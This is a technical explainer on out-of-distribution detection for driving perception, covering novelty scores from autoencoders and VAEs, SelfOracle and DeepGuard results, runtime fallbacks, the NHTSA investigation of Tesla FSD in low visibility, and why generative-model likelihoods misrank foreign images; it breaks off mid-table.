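# Out-of-distribution detection and decision-relevant uncertainty in learned driving perception

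## Background: when should a car stop trusting its perception?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that come from a different distribution than its training data. In automated driving the inputs are mainly camera images, and the aim is to detect when the car should no longer rely on its perception. Researchers have proposed two signals for this. The first is a novelty score, a number meant to rise as an image becomes less like the training images. The second is decision-relevant uncertainty, which is uncertainty that, if resolved, could change which action is best, such as uncertainty about whether the car is about to hit something. The two signals can disagree, since an image may look strange for reasons irrelevant to driving.

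### From camera image to driving variables

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides an autonomous system into four stages. Sensors record the surroundings, perception turns the recordings into a description of the scene, planning predicts what may happen next and selects an action, and low-level controllers carry it out.

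A colour image reaches the perception stage as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A learned perception model is a function that uses those numbers to compute the few variables that driving requires. In practice, it is nearly always a deep neural network. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training procedure sets its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) from examples.

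Networks differ in what they output. Some mark free space, the ground that the car can enter, by giving each patch of the image a probability of being drivable. Others list objects, as in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026), where each perception model gives the class, position and orientation of every object it detects. A network can also predict an event, such as a collision. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a small robot car whose network takes one image of 64 by 36 pixels and a sequence of 16 planned actions, and predicts collision for each of the next 16 time steps.

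Finally, the output may be the action itself, such as a steering angle. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) contrasts this end-to-end design, in which one network maps observations directly to actions, with a modular design that separates perception, prediction, planning and control. An end-to-end system may lack the intermediate description of the scene that a separate component can check in a modular system.

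*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested a car in the driving simulator CARLA with and without learned perception. When the car received the true state of the world from the simulator, it finished all 54 test scenarios safely. When it used a learned perception module instead, it finished 9 safely, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle in front or left its lane. The controllers could evidently cope when they had correct information, so safety in these scenarios depended heavily on perception. The experiment does not establish that the images in those 45 scenarios were unlike the training images, since a perception model can fail on familiar images too.

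### Why distance from the training data matters

Training searches for the weights w that make the correct answers in the training set as probable as possible. It maximises Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w), summed over the training images xᵢ, where yᵢ is the correct output for xᵢ. Images outside the training set do not appear in this sum, so whatever the network computes for them is a by-product of fitting the training images.

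This by-product is good for many new images. If the training set has thousands of views of a corridor, a new view from half a metre further along differs little from the nearby ones, and the same weights usually work. The training distribution is the range of images that the training data came from, along with how often each kind occurs, and networks tend to do well on new images from it. The further an image is from this distribution, the fewer training examples constrain the network's answer. Sinha and colleagues add that a network can also fail because it learned a pattern that held in the training data by accident. Their example is a household robot that identifies cookware partly by the kitchen behind it, and then fails to identify a pan on a sofa.

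More data of the same kind does not fix this. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a vision system that learned to drive in cities and is then used on a country road. More city images would improve its estimates only for cities. Broader data helps more, and manufacturers are seeking it. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints Tesla's release notes for version 15 of its driver-assistance system, which describe an image encoder trained on millions of internet videos to improve generalisation. But no finite dataset covers everything a car can encounter on the road. The network's stated confidence is also a poor guide to where the coverage ends, because classification networks often assign high probability to wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs.

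### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Images on the road can depart from the training distribution in different ways. A covariate shift changes the distribution of images, p(x), but not the distribution of correct outputs given an image, p(y | x). This happens when a car drives at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The images are darker, but the correct output for a pedestrian at the kerb is the same as at noon.

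In a semantic shift, the content of the scene changes, as when a traffic-sign detector encounters a type of sign absent from its training data. If the network can only choose from a fixed list of known signs, every choice is wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) also counts novel attributes of known objects and unusual interactions between objects as semantic shifts. Hodge and colleagues point out that a car may need to respond differently to a blurred road sign than to a sign it has never encountered.

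### The black ceiling and the traffic cone

A small robot car learns to avoid collisions using training data from buildings with white ceilings and no traffic cones. It then enters a building with a black ceiling and later comes upon a traffic cone in a corridor. The black ceiling and the cone are both new to the perception model, but only the cone matters, because it is the only one the car could hit.

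The example comes from McAllister and colleagues, whose method a later section covers. Their black ceiling is hypothetical, but they tested the cone in a simulation. The car gathered its training data among one set of objects, then drove through an environment with orange and white cones added.

The ceiling is a covariate shift and the cone a semantic one, but the type of shift does not determine whether it is dangerous. Darkness and fog change only the appearance of a scene, yet they can hide a pedestrian. An unfamiliar sculpture behind a shop window is a new kind of object, but it has no effect on the right steering angle. The size of the visual change does not determine the danger either. A ceiling may fill a third of the image while a distant cone covers a few dozen pixels, so a comparison that counts every pixel equally could well rate the ceiling as more novel.

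### The runtime monitor

A runtime monitor accepts or rejects the perception model's output while the car is driving. In its simplest form, it computes a score s(x) from the current image x and hands control to a fallback whenever s(x) exceeds a fixed threshold τ.

Designers can choose what the score should measure, and Dario and colleagues sort monitors by that choice. An operational-domain monitor checks whether the car is in conditions its engineers designed it for, such as certain weather or roads. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. A model-scope monitor is meant to detect inputs on which this particular model is not accurate enough, whether or not they resemble the training data. The same calculation may serve as an out-of-distribution monitor or a model-scope monitor, depending on which goal its designers evaluate it against.

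Fallbacks vary in severity. When the anomaly monitor of Aslam and colleagues detects an object foreign to the training data, the car switches to a simpler perception system with no learned parts, which groups laser-scanner points into clusters and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. If that is not enough, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) proposes a camera-health score divided into three bands by two thresholds. If the camera is healthy, the car drives normally. If it is degraded, the car might keep a longer following distance, and if its condition is critical, the car issues a warning, hands over to the driver or performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre. A moving vehicle always needs some fallback because it cannot simply do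 nothing, but Sinha and colleagues warn that the fallback may create its own hazards, as when a delivery drone with failing vision lands on a busy road. The section on safety and autonomous driving discusses how much driving is lost to fallbacks.

Monitors of this general kind are already on the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires an attentive human driver despite its name, relies on cameras alone. Its "degradation detection system" should notice poor visibility and warn the driver, who is the fallback. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, began investigating this system in October 2024. It closed the preliminary stage in March 2026 with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which describes the problem as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.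 Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* counts nine incidents, including one that killed a pedestrian. It quotes the regulator's finding that in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system missed common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla has since updated the system, but the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The investigation is now at a more thorough stage, an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). On 2 July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It has not so far concluded that the cars have a defect.

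### Counting correct and false alarms

Researchers evaluate a monitor on images they already know it should reject (positives) or accept (negatives). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives it rejects. The false positive rate (FPR), or false alarm rate, is the share of negatives it rejects.

Take ten invented images. Four show a cone, and their novelty scores are 90, 80, 60 and 30. Six show an ordinary corridor with a white ceiling, and score 70, 50, 40, 20, 10 and 5. Suppose that the monitor ought to reject the cones and accept the rest. Three different thresholds then give these results:

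| Threshold | Cones rejected | TPR | Ordinary images rejected | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| 55 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| 25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 of 6 | 50% |

A lower threshold catches more cones but also raises more false alarms. Plotting the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. In the example there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a cone and an ordinary image, and the cone scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or about 0.83. A score that ranks every positive above every negative has an AUROC of 1, and a score unrelated to the label has one near 0.5.

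The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a car uses only one, so Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to specify a detector by its false positive rate at a stated true positive rate. The AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the positives are. If one image in a thousand contains a cone, the invented monitor would produce about 220 false alarms for each correct alarm at a threshold of 55. Timing is left out too, so a rejection in the last image before a crash counts as a success even though it comes too late for a driver to brake.

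The AUROC also depends on which images the evaluator labels positive, even if the scores stay the same. Suppose we add six images of the black ceiling without any cone, each with a score of 95. If "positive" means "unlike the training data", the ceiling images count as positives along with the cones, and the AUROC rises to 56/60, or 0.93. If it means "contains an unfamiliar obstacle", the ceiling images count as negatives, and the AUROC falls to 20/48, or 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

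### The argument for falling back on novelty

The case for letting a novelty score trigger the fallback is seldom set out in full. It can be put as four premises:

1. A high novelty score means that the image is unlike the training images.
2. On images unlike the training images, the perception model's output is probably wrong.
3. The error concerns something that affects what the car should do.
4. When the output is probably wrong about something that affects what the car should do, falling back is better than driving on.

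If all four claims hold, a high novelty score is a reason to stop trusting the perception model and fall back. Each claim needs different evidence. The first is about the generative model that supplies the score, and researchers can check it with images whose origin they know. Checking the second requires data on the perception model's actual errors on unfamiliar images. The third depends on whether correcting the error would change the best action, as it would if the model had missed a cone in the car's path. The fourth compares falling back with carrying on, so it depends on the risk of each and on how much driving the fallback gives up.

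## Reconstruction error and likelihood as novelty scores

The first of the four premises was that a high novelty score means an unfamiliar image. Driving researchers have often computed this score with an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs images and tends to reconstruct unfamiliar ones badly. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also estimates how probable an image is.

### Copying an image through a bottleneck

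An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which turns an image x into a short list of numbers called the code, z = f(x), and a decoder g, which turns the code back into an image x′ = g(z) of the original size. The code is much smaller than the image, and the layer that holds it is called the bottleneck. In the driving autoencoder from *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019), the encoder reduces a greyscale image of 60 by 160 pixels from 9,600 numbers to 16.

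The usual measure of the copy's quality is the mean squared pixel error. For an image of width W and height H with C colour channels, it is

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) · Σ (x[c, i, j] − x′[c, i, j])²

where the sum runs over every channel c and every pixel position i, j. Training adjusts the weights of both parts until the average error on the training images is small. Nobody has to label anything, because the correct output for each image is the image itself. On the road, the monitor encodes and decodes each new camera image and uses d as the novelty score.

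The bottleneck should make the network copy unfamiliar images poorly. Sixteen numbers cannot hold 9,600 independent pixel values, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training images. If those images all show corridors, a few numbers for the robot's position and heading may be enough for the decoder to redraw the walls and floor. When an image breaks those regularities, the code cannot represent the difference, and the decoder produces something closer to the corridors it was trained on.

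A made-up example with two-pixel images shows how this works and how it fails. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and in every training image the two pixels are equally bright, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. One number is therefore enough to encode each image. The encoder takes the average of the two pixels, and the decoder gives both pixels that value. The training image (0.4, 0.4) comes back unchanged, with an error of 0. The new image (0.9, 0.1) has an average of 0.5, so it comes back as (0.5, 0.5) with an error of (0.4² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.16, and the score detects it. But the new image (0.9, 0.9) also comes back unchanged, with an error of 0, even though it is brighter than any training image. The autoencoder has learned that the two pixels are equal, so it can copy any image with equal pixels, including those outside the training range.

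### A robot that falls back on a bad copy

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) used an autoencoder to decide when a robot should trust its neural network. Chen and colleagues describe the robot as a model race car that used a collision-avoidance network to drive through a hallway. The autoencoder learned from the training images, and the monitor rejected any new image whose reconstruction error exceeded the 99th percentile of the training errors.

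Engineers can set this threshold without any novel images. An older rule derives it from the largest error on the training images, so one odd image can raise the threshold for all of them. The 99th percentile is less sensitive to outliers, but it causes some false alarms because one training image in a hundred lies above it by definition. The false alarm rate may be higher on new images of familiar places, because the autoencoder fits its training images more closely than any others.

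When the monitor flagged an image as novel, the robot reverted to what Richter and Roy call a safe prior behaviour. In familiar types of environments, where it could rely on the network, it drove 50% faster than with the safe baseline alone. Richter explains in his 2017 doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, that the robot could drive faster because camera images carry useful information from well beyond the distance at which a robot can reliably measure the geometry around it. The robot could therefore judge the risk of collision further ahead.

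The fallback also let the robot collect training images while it drove cautiously through an unfamiliar place, and a self-supervised procedure labelled them without human help. Richter reports that the system could start with no training and gradually add to the types of environment its training covered. A false alarm in this design slows the robot and gives it some data it may not have needed.

The 50% is the gain from trusting the network when the monitor allows it. The safety of the arrangement depends on how often the monitor accepts an image on which the network is wrong, which the 50% does not measure.

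### Good copies of new things, bad copies of familiar ones

*Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) repeats one of Richter and Roy's tests, in which an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits has to recognise letters as novel. All 100 letters scored above the novelty threshold and all 100 digits scored below it. For a harder test, Rausch and colleagues removed the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training set and tested 100 images of them. The autoencoder reconstructed 83 of these well enough for them to pass as familiar.

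A plausible reason is that a 3 consists of strokes that also occur in an 8 or a 9, and a code of 50 numbers was large enough to recombine them. Narrowing the bottleneck to 7 numbers helped, and adding wider layers on either side of it helped more. The last variant in the table below replaces the pixel error with a classifier that names the digit in the original and in the copy, and the monitor raises an alarm if the two names differ. For comparison, Rausch and colleagues tested a monitor with no autoencoder, which raised an alarm whenever the digit classifier's highest probability was below 99%. Each column is out of 100 images.

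| Monitor | Familiar digits flagged | Held-out digits flagged | Letters flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, code of 50 numbers | 0 | 17 | 100 |
| Autoencoder, code of 7 numbers | 2 | 42 | 100 |
| The same with wider outer layers | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| Classifier's answers for original and copy compared | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Classifier's confidence alone | 3 | 86 | 31 |

The variant that catches every held-out digit also rejects a fifth of the familiar ones. The improvement is probably optimistic too, because Rausch and colleagues found the best arrangement of layers by experimenting on this same task, and engineers cannot tune a car's autoencoder on novelties that nobody has encountered yet.

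Autoencoders have the opposite problem on images of real roads, where they reconstruct even familiar scenes poorly. In *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 11,000 daytime, clear-weather images from American roads. They compared its errors on new clear-weather images with its errors on about 24,000 daytime images with clouds, rain, fog or snow and about 28,000 nighttime images. The errors hardly differed, apart from a marginal gap between day and night. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem with images from real driving in California. Their autoencoder produced blurry reconstructions of both familiar roads and an unfamiliar indoor track, so blur was a poor indicator of novelty. They report that Richter and Roy had expected pixel error to fail on such varied training images.

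To address this problem, Ranjbar and colleagues trained a network to map each image to 256 features instead of reconstructing it, so that similar images get similar features. Their novelty score is M(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ), where f(x) is the image's feature vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training images' feature vectors. This squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the average, giving less weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary a lot. The score separated clear days from bad weather and night. It also placed images from Karlsruhe, mostly taken on clear days, closer to the American training set than American images of rain and snow, as one would hope.

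Chen and colleagues kept the autoencoder but replaced mean squared error with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. In one of their examples, a brightened image and a noisy one have almost the same mean squared error, 90.6 and 91.7, but their structural similarity scores are 0.98 and 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. They also added a first step that keeps only the parts of the image that most influence the steering network. With both changes, the autoencoder's copies of new images from the familiar roads scored about 0.7 on average, and its copies of images from the indoor track scored close to 0. This was a fairly easy test, because a public road and an indoor model track are very different. The first step also requires access to the inside of the steering network, which a plain autoencoder does not need.

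### From copying error to likelihood

A reconstruction error of 0.05 has no meaning in terms of probability. A VAE supplies one by treating every image as the result of a random process in two steps. The process first draws the hidden variables z from a standard normal distribution p(z). The decoder then turns z into an image x′, and random noise with variance σ² is added to every pixel value. The probability density of an image x is the average over everything the process could have drawn:

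p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

Nobody can calculate this integral directly for a realistic decoder, and random sampling is hopeless because almost every z produces an image quite unlike x. The encoder narrows the search. Given x, it outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each hidden variable, and these define a distribution q(z | x) over the values that could plausibly have produced x. For any such q the following equation holds exactly:

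log p(x) = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

Here E_q is an average over values of z drawn from q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is never negative. The last term contains the true distribution of z given the image, which is unknown. Dropping this term cannot increase the right-hand side, so the sum of the first two terms is a lower bound on log p(x). Training maximizes this bound on the training images.

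The first term measures fit. With normally distributed pixel noise and D pixel values in the image, log p(x | z) equals −‖x − x′‖² / 2σ² − (D/2) log 2πσ², which is the squared copying error, rescaled and shifted by a constant. The second term, the regularisation term, penalises codes far from the standard normal distribution. For one hidden variable the penalty is ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²). If s is 0.5, the penalty is 0.34 for a mean of 0.2 and 2.32 for a mean of 2. This term could in principle detect the two-pixel image (0.9, 0.9), whose copy was perfect but whose code lay outside the range of the training codes.

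To get an approximate negative log-likelihood (NLL) from a trained VAE, the monitor encodes the image, draws one or more values of z from q, decodes them, averages the fit term, subtracts the penalty and reverses the sign. The result is an upper bound on the NLL under the model. For a closer estimate, the monitor draws K values of z, averages p(x | z) p(z) / q(z | x), and takes minus the logarithm of that average. This estimate approaches the model's NLL as K grows. Since p(x) is a density and can exceed 1, the NLL can be negative, and only comparisons between images are meaningful.

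In practice the fit term tends to dominate. A colour image of 64 by 36 pixels has 6,912 values. With σ = 0.1, a rise in the mean squared error from 0.010 to 0.011 adds about 346 to the NLL. If the VAE has 32 latent variables and every mean moves from 0.2 to 2, the penalty rises by only about 63. This NLL is therefore largely a rescaled reconstruction error, with the same weaknesses. Even an exact NLL can be low for images from outside the training distribution, for reasons covered in the next section.

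A common variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by a factor β during training. If β is above 1, the training objective is still a lower bound on log p(x), but a looser one, so an engineer who wants an NLL should set β back to 1 when scoring images. Duckietown (2025), a platform for small robot cars, describes a 2021 project that ran a β-VAE on the cars to detect unfamiliar images in real time.

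### SelfOracle: predicting crashes from bad copies

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) tested whether a score can warn of a crash, whereas the tests described so far were about recognising unfamiliar images. Their tool, SelfOracle, monitors the images from a car's central camera while a separate network steers the car in a simulator made by Udacity, an online school.

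SelfOracle's autoencoder learns from images recorded in sunny conditions, and the tool then models the errors on those images with a Gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail that covers only positive numbers. The argument for this choice is that if each pixel's error is roughly normal with mean zero, the sum of the squared errors is roughly Gamma-distributed. The user states an acceptable false alarm rate ε, and the threshold is the error that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability ε:

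θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is the cumulative distribution function. In one of Stocco and Calzana's examples, the fitted distribution has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate of 392. Its mean is then 15/392, or about 0.038. Accepting 5% false alarms puts the threshold at about 0.056, and accepting 1% puts it at about 0.065.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the reconstruction leaves out an unfamiliar object completely, with a squared error of 0.25 on each of its pixels. The object has to cover about a tenth of an otherwise average image to raise the score from 0.038 to 0.065. Fog covers the whole image, so it can raise the score by the same amount with a much smaller error per pixel.

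SelfOracle also compares the average of the last k errors with the threshold, so that one odd image does not set off an alarm. This suits weather that builds up gradually, but it delays the alarm when something appears suddenly.

The test used three steering networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, on three tracks. Each network could complete several laps in sunny conditions without crashing or leaving the road. Stocco and Calzana then added a day and night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or combined the cycle with one of the three kinds of weather. With the original sunny condition, this made eight conditions and, across all networks and tracks, 72 simulations. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a window of about three seconds that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle was evaluated afterwards on recorded images, so it did not intervene in the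 driving.

The VAE had 526 such windows and raised an alarm in 405 of them, or 77%. The preprint's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal conditions for this result, but its detailed results show 4.6%. With ε set to 1%, the VAE caught 56%. The table gives the totals over all three steering networks. DeepRoad is an earlier method that compares image features from a general-purpose classifier. Stocco and Calzana rebuilt it because its code was not public.

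| Score | AUROC | Correct alarms, ε = 5% | False alarms in sun, ε = 5% | Correct alarms, ε = 1% | False alarms in sun, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.924 | 77.0% | 4.6% | 55.9% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, one hidden layer | 0.907 | 72.4% | 5.2% | 59.7% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, five layers | 0.911 | 55.9% | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.9% |
| Next-image prediction (LSTM) | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0% | 3.5% | 0% |
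| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 3.6% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 5.4% | 20.9% | 4.0% |

The simplest autoencoder did about as well as the VAE, which is unsurprising because SelfOracle uses only the VAE's reconstruction error, not its likelihood.

The LSTM, a network that predicts the current image from the ones before it, has nearly the highest AUROC in the table, yet at the 5% setting it caught fewer than one crash in ten. It ranked the windows well, but its fitted threshold was so high that it produced no false alarms in sunny weather, instead of the expected rate of about 5%. This may be partly because the Gamma distribution describes single errors, while the alarm depends on an average, which varies less.

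### New and hard at the same time

The steering networks were not trained on rain, snow, fog or darkness, which also make a road harder to see. The crashes in these simulations therefore happened in images that were both unfamiliar and difficult. The results cannot show whether the score worked because the images were new, or because heavy rain hides the edge of the road and is also hard to reconstruct.

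To separate novelty from difficulty, a test would need harmless novelties, such as the black ceiling, and familiar scenes on which the steering network fails. SelfOracle's test has no such failures in familiar scenes, because the networks were chosen and trained to drive safely in sunny weather. The milder stretches of bad weather, where the car stayed on the road, are close to harmless novelties. In the changed conditions, the VAE raised false alarms in 11.9% of the windows that did not lead to a crash, compared with 4.6% in sunshine. So novelty alone set it off more often, though far less often than the conditions before a crash did. This is evidence that the score followed the severity of the weather, which makes an image both more unusual and harder for the steering network.

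The same doubt applies to the warning time. Stocco and Calzana found that predictions were almost as good six seconds before a crash as shortly before it. They advise caution because the simulated weather changed smoothly and was already abnormal long before the car got into trouble. A detector that gives six seconds' warning in fog that has been thickening for half a minute may not give as much warning of an obstacle that appears suddenly, such as a cone.

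*DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) uses autoencoders in the same way as SelfOracle, but it also intervenes. Depending on the size of the reconstruction error, the car slows down, brakes hard or safely switches off autonomous mode. In the modified simulator from SelfOracle, DeepGuard's best variant predicted 93% of collisions and lane departures for Chauffeur, 83% for DAVE-2 and 80% for Epoch. The interventions prevented 89% of the predicted failures. If that share was the same for all three networks, DeepGuard prevented between 71% and 83% of all failures.

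This is better evidence for the fourth premise, that falling back is better than driving on, than a count of correct alarms would be. It still doesn't separate novelty from difficulty, since the weather came from the same simulator. Slowing down in fog also prevents crashes whatever triggers it, so a simple fog sensor might have achieved some of the same benefit.

### Diffusion models, video models and trained failure monitors

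Diffusion models, which now produce the most realistic images, can also score novelty by reconstruction error. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To score a camera image, an engineer adds a known amount of noise, lets the model remove it and measures how far the result is from the original. The noise plays the role of an autoencoder's bottleneck because it destroys detail, which the model replaces with what was common in its training images. The amount of noise matters in the same way as the size of an autoencoder's code. With too little noise, the model reproduces even unfamiliar images nearly intact, and with too much, it turns even a familiar street into a different one. Repeating the procedure at several noise levels avoids having to choose one, but it takes many passes through a large network for each image, whereas an autoencoder needs one. This is a real obstacle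 on a car that has to score ten or more images a second.

A video model predicts the next images from the previous ones, and its prediction error can serve as the novelty score. SelfOracle's LSTM was a small early example. The error can rise when the motion in a scene is strange even though each image looks normal, for instance when a car ahead slides sideways. It also rises for ordinary events that are hard to predict. A pedestrian who turns round may cause a large error even if the training data contain many pedestrians.

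Some recent work trains monitors directly on examples of failure instead of scoring novelty. Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied such monitors for LaneSegNet, which maps lanes, and VAD, which plans the car's path. One type of monitor uses the network's internal activations to predict whether its output will be badly wrong. It reached an AUROC of 0.780 for LaneSegNet and 0.868 for VAD. Monitors without access to the network's internals did better. A monitor given only the predicted map reached 0.825 for LaneSegNet, and one given the car's own state, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924 for VAD.

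That last number equals the AUROC of SelfOracle's VAE, but the two are not comparable because the failures, data and driving networks all differ. Advani's result suggests that engineers lose little by ignoring the driving network's internals, as an autoencoder does. Unlike an autoencoder, which needs no examples labelled as failures, Advani's monitors must be trained on many.

### The best case for novelty scores

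The greatest advantage of novelty scores is probably that they need no examples of failure. Serious failures are rare and dangerous to collect, and engineers can train the car to avoid the ones they have already recorded. A monitor trained on past failures may miss a new kind. An autoencoder needs only the driving network's training images, without labels, and its threshold comes from the same images. A manufacturer can add it to a driving network bought from someone else, or keep it when the network changes, as long as the training images stay the same.

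A novelty score also does not depend on the driving network's own confidence. Richter and Roy chose an autoencoder partly because the usual methods of estimating a network's uncertainty may be inaccurate on inputs very different from its training data, which is where a monitor matters most. In the small digit experiment of Rausch and colleagues, the classifier was trained only on digits, yet it assigned 69 of the 100 letters to some digit with a probability above 99%, while the autoencoder flagged all 100. The classifier did better on the held-out digits, where its low confidence caught 86 and the plain autoencoder caught 17, which is a good argument for running both.

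But a monitor that ignores the driving network does not account for how well that network handles unfamiliar conditions, and the better the network handles them, the more often the monitor's alarms are false. Chen and colleagues state that their method does not try to determine whether the steering output is correct. In SelfOracle's results, Chauffeur coped with the bad weather better than the other two networks, with 121 windows that preceded a crash compared with 196 for DAVE-2. The VAE scored the weather in the same way for both, and about one in three of its alarms in the changed conditions was correct for DAVE-2, but only one in five for Chauffeur.

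## Why a generative model can misjudge which images are foreign

The first premise fails if foreign images, those from outside the training distribution, get lower novelty scores than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this happens with the NLL of several kinds of generative model.

### House numbers that score as more familiar than photographs

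Most of their experiments used Glow, which is a normalizing flow. A flow is a network f that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x), and it also works in reverse. If z follows a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard normal, the density of the image is given by

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Unlike a VAE, a flow gives the exact likelihood under the model, so a loose bound cannot explain the flow's mistakes.

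Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the NLL of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of images of house numbers from SVHN, in bits per dimension (the NLL with base-2 logarithms, divided by the number of pixel values). The new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. This means the model's density for a typical house number was around 2³³⁰⁰ times its density for a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on.

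The same thing happened with greyscale images. A Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, gave new clothing images 2.958 bits per dimension and handwritten digits 1.833. It also happened with models trained on faces and on ImageNet, a large and varied set of photographs, and with two other types of model, a VAE and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. However, a Glow trained on house numbers did not make the reverse error of giving CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood.

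Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an AUROC of 0.083 when they used Glow's negative log-likelihood as a novelty score to separate SVHN house numbers from familiar CIFAR-10 photographs. A house number therefore scored higher than a photograph only about 8% of the time. A threshold low enough to reject most house numbers would also reject nearly every photograph.

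### Grey images and simple images

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by the variance of the pixels. The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs, but they vary less around those averages. If a density peaks near the average, images that stay close to it get a higher density, whatever they show. For a version of Glow with a constant volume term, a second-order approximation of the difference in average log-likelihood gives

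E[log p(SVHN)] − E[log p(CIFAR-10)] ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which the pixel variance of CIFAR-10, summed over the image, exceeds that of SVHN in the three colour channels. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of p_z. None of the terms can be negative, so no choice of weights reverses the sign. The approximation is crude, and this version covers only the constant-volume Glow. But Nalisnick and colleagues used it to predict that shifting an image's pixels towards mid-grey would raise its likelihood, and their test confirmed the prediction.

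Fog also reduces contrast, so an NLL monitor could in principle rate a foggy road as more familiar than a clear one. The error might be worse for a camera blinded by mud or glare, because its images are close to a single colour, and single-colour images had the highest likelihood of all the inputs to the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. SelfOracle's reconstruction errors did rise in simulated bad weather, so this failure is not inevitable.

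Serrà and colleagues give a broader explanation, that the likelihood mostly measures how complex an image is. They simplified images of random noise by averaging them over increasingly large blocks of pixels, and a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave them a higher likelihood at each step. They also estimated the complexity of real images from their file size after lossless compression, for example as PNGs. Across all their collections, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. They conclude that file size alone would detect foreign images about as well as the generative model does.

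### Subtracting what a second model explains

The repair that Serrà and colleagues propose is to subtract the complexity. Their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed file size and both terms are in bits per dimension. Suppose a familiar photograph has an NLL of 3.5 and compresses to 4.5 bits per dimension, while a house number has an NLL of 2.4 and compresses to 2.6. (The file sizes are invented.) The scores are −1.0 and −0.2, so the house number now counts as more foreign. The compressor serves as a second probability model, one that covers images in general, and S is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability under the compressor and the probability under the trained model.

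The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10. A score that rates new CIFAR-10 photographs as familiar would have an AUROC of about 0.5 in the last row.

| Images tested | Glow, NLL | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, NLL | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
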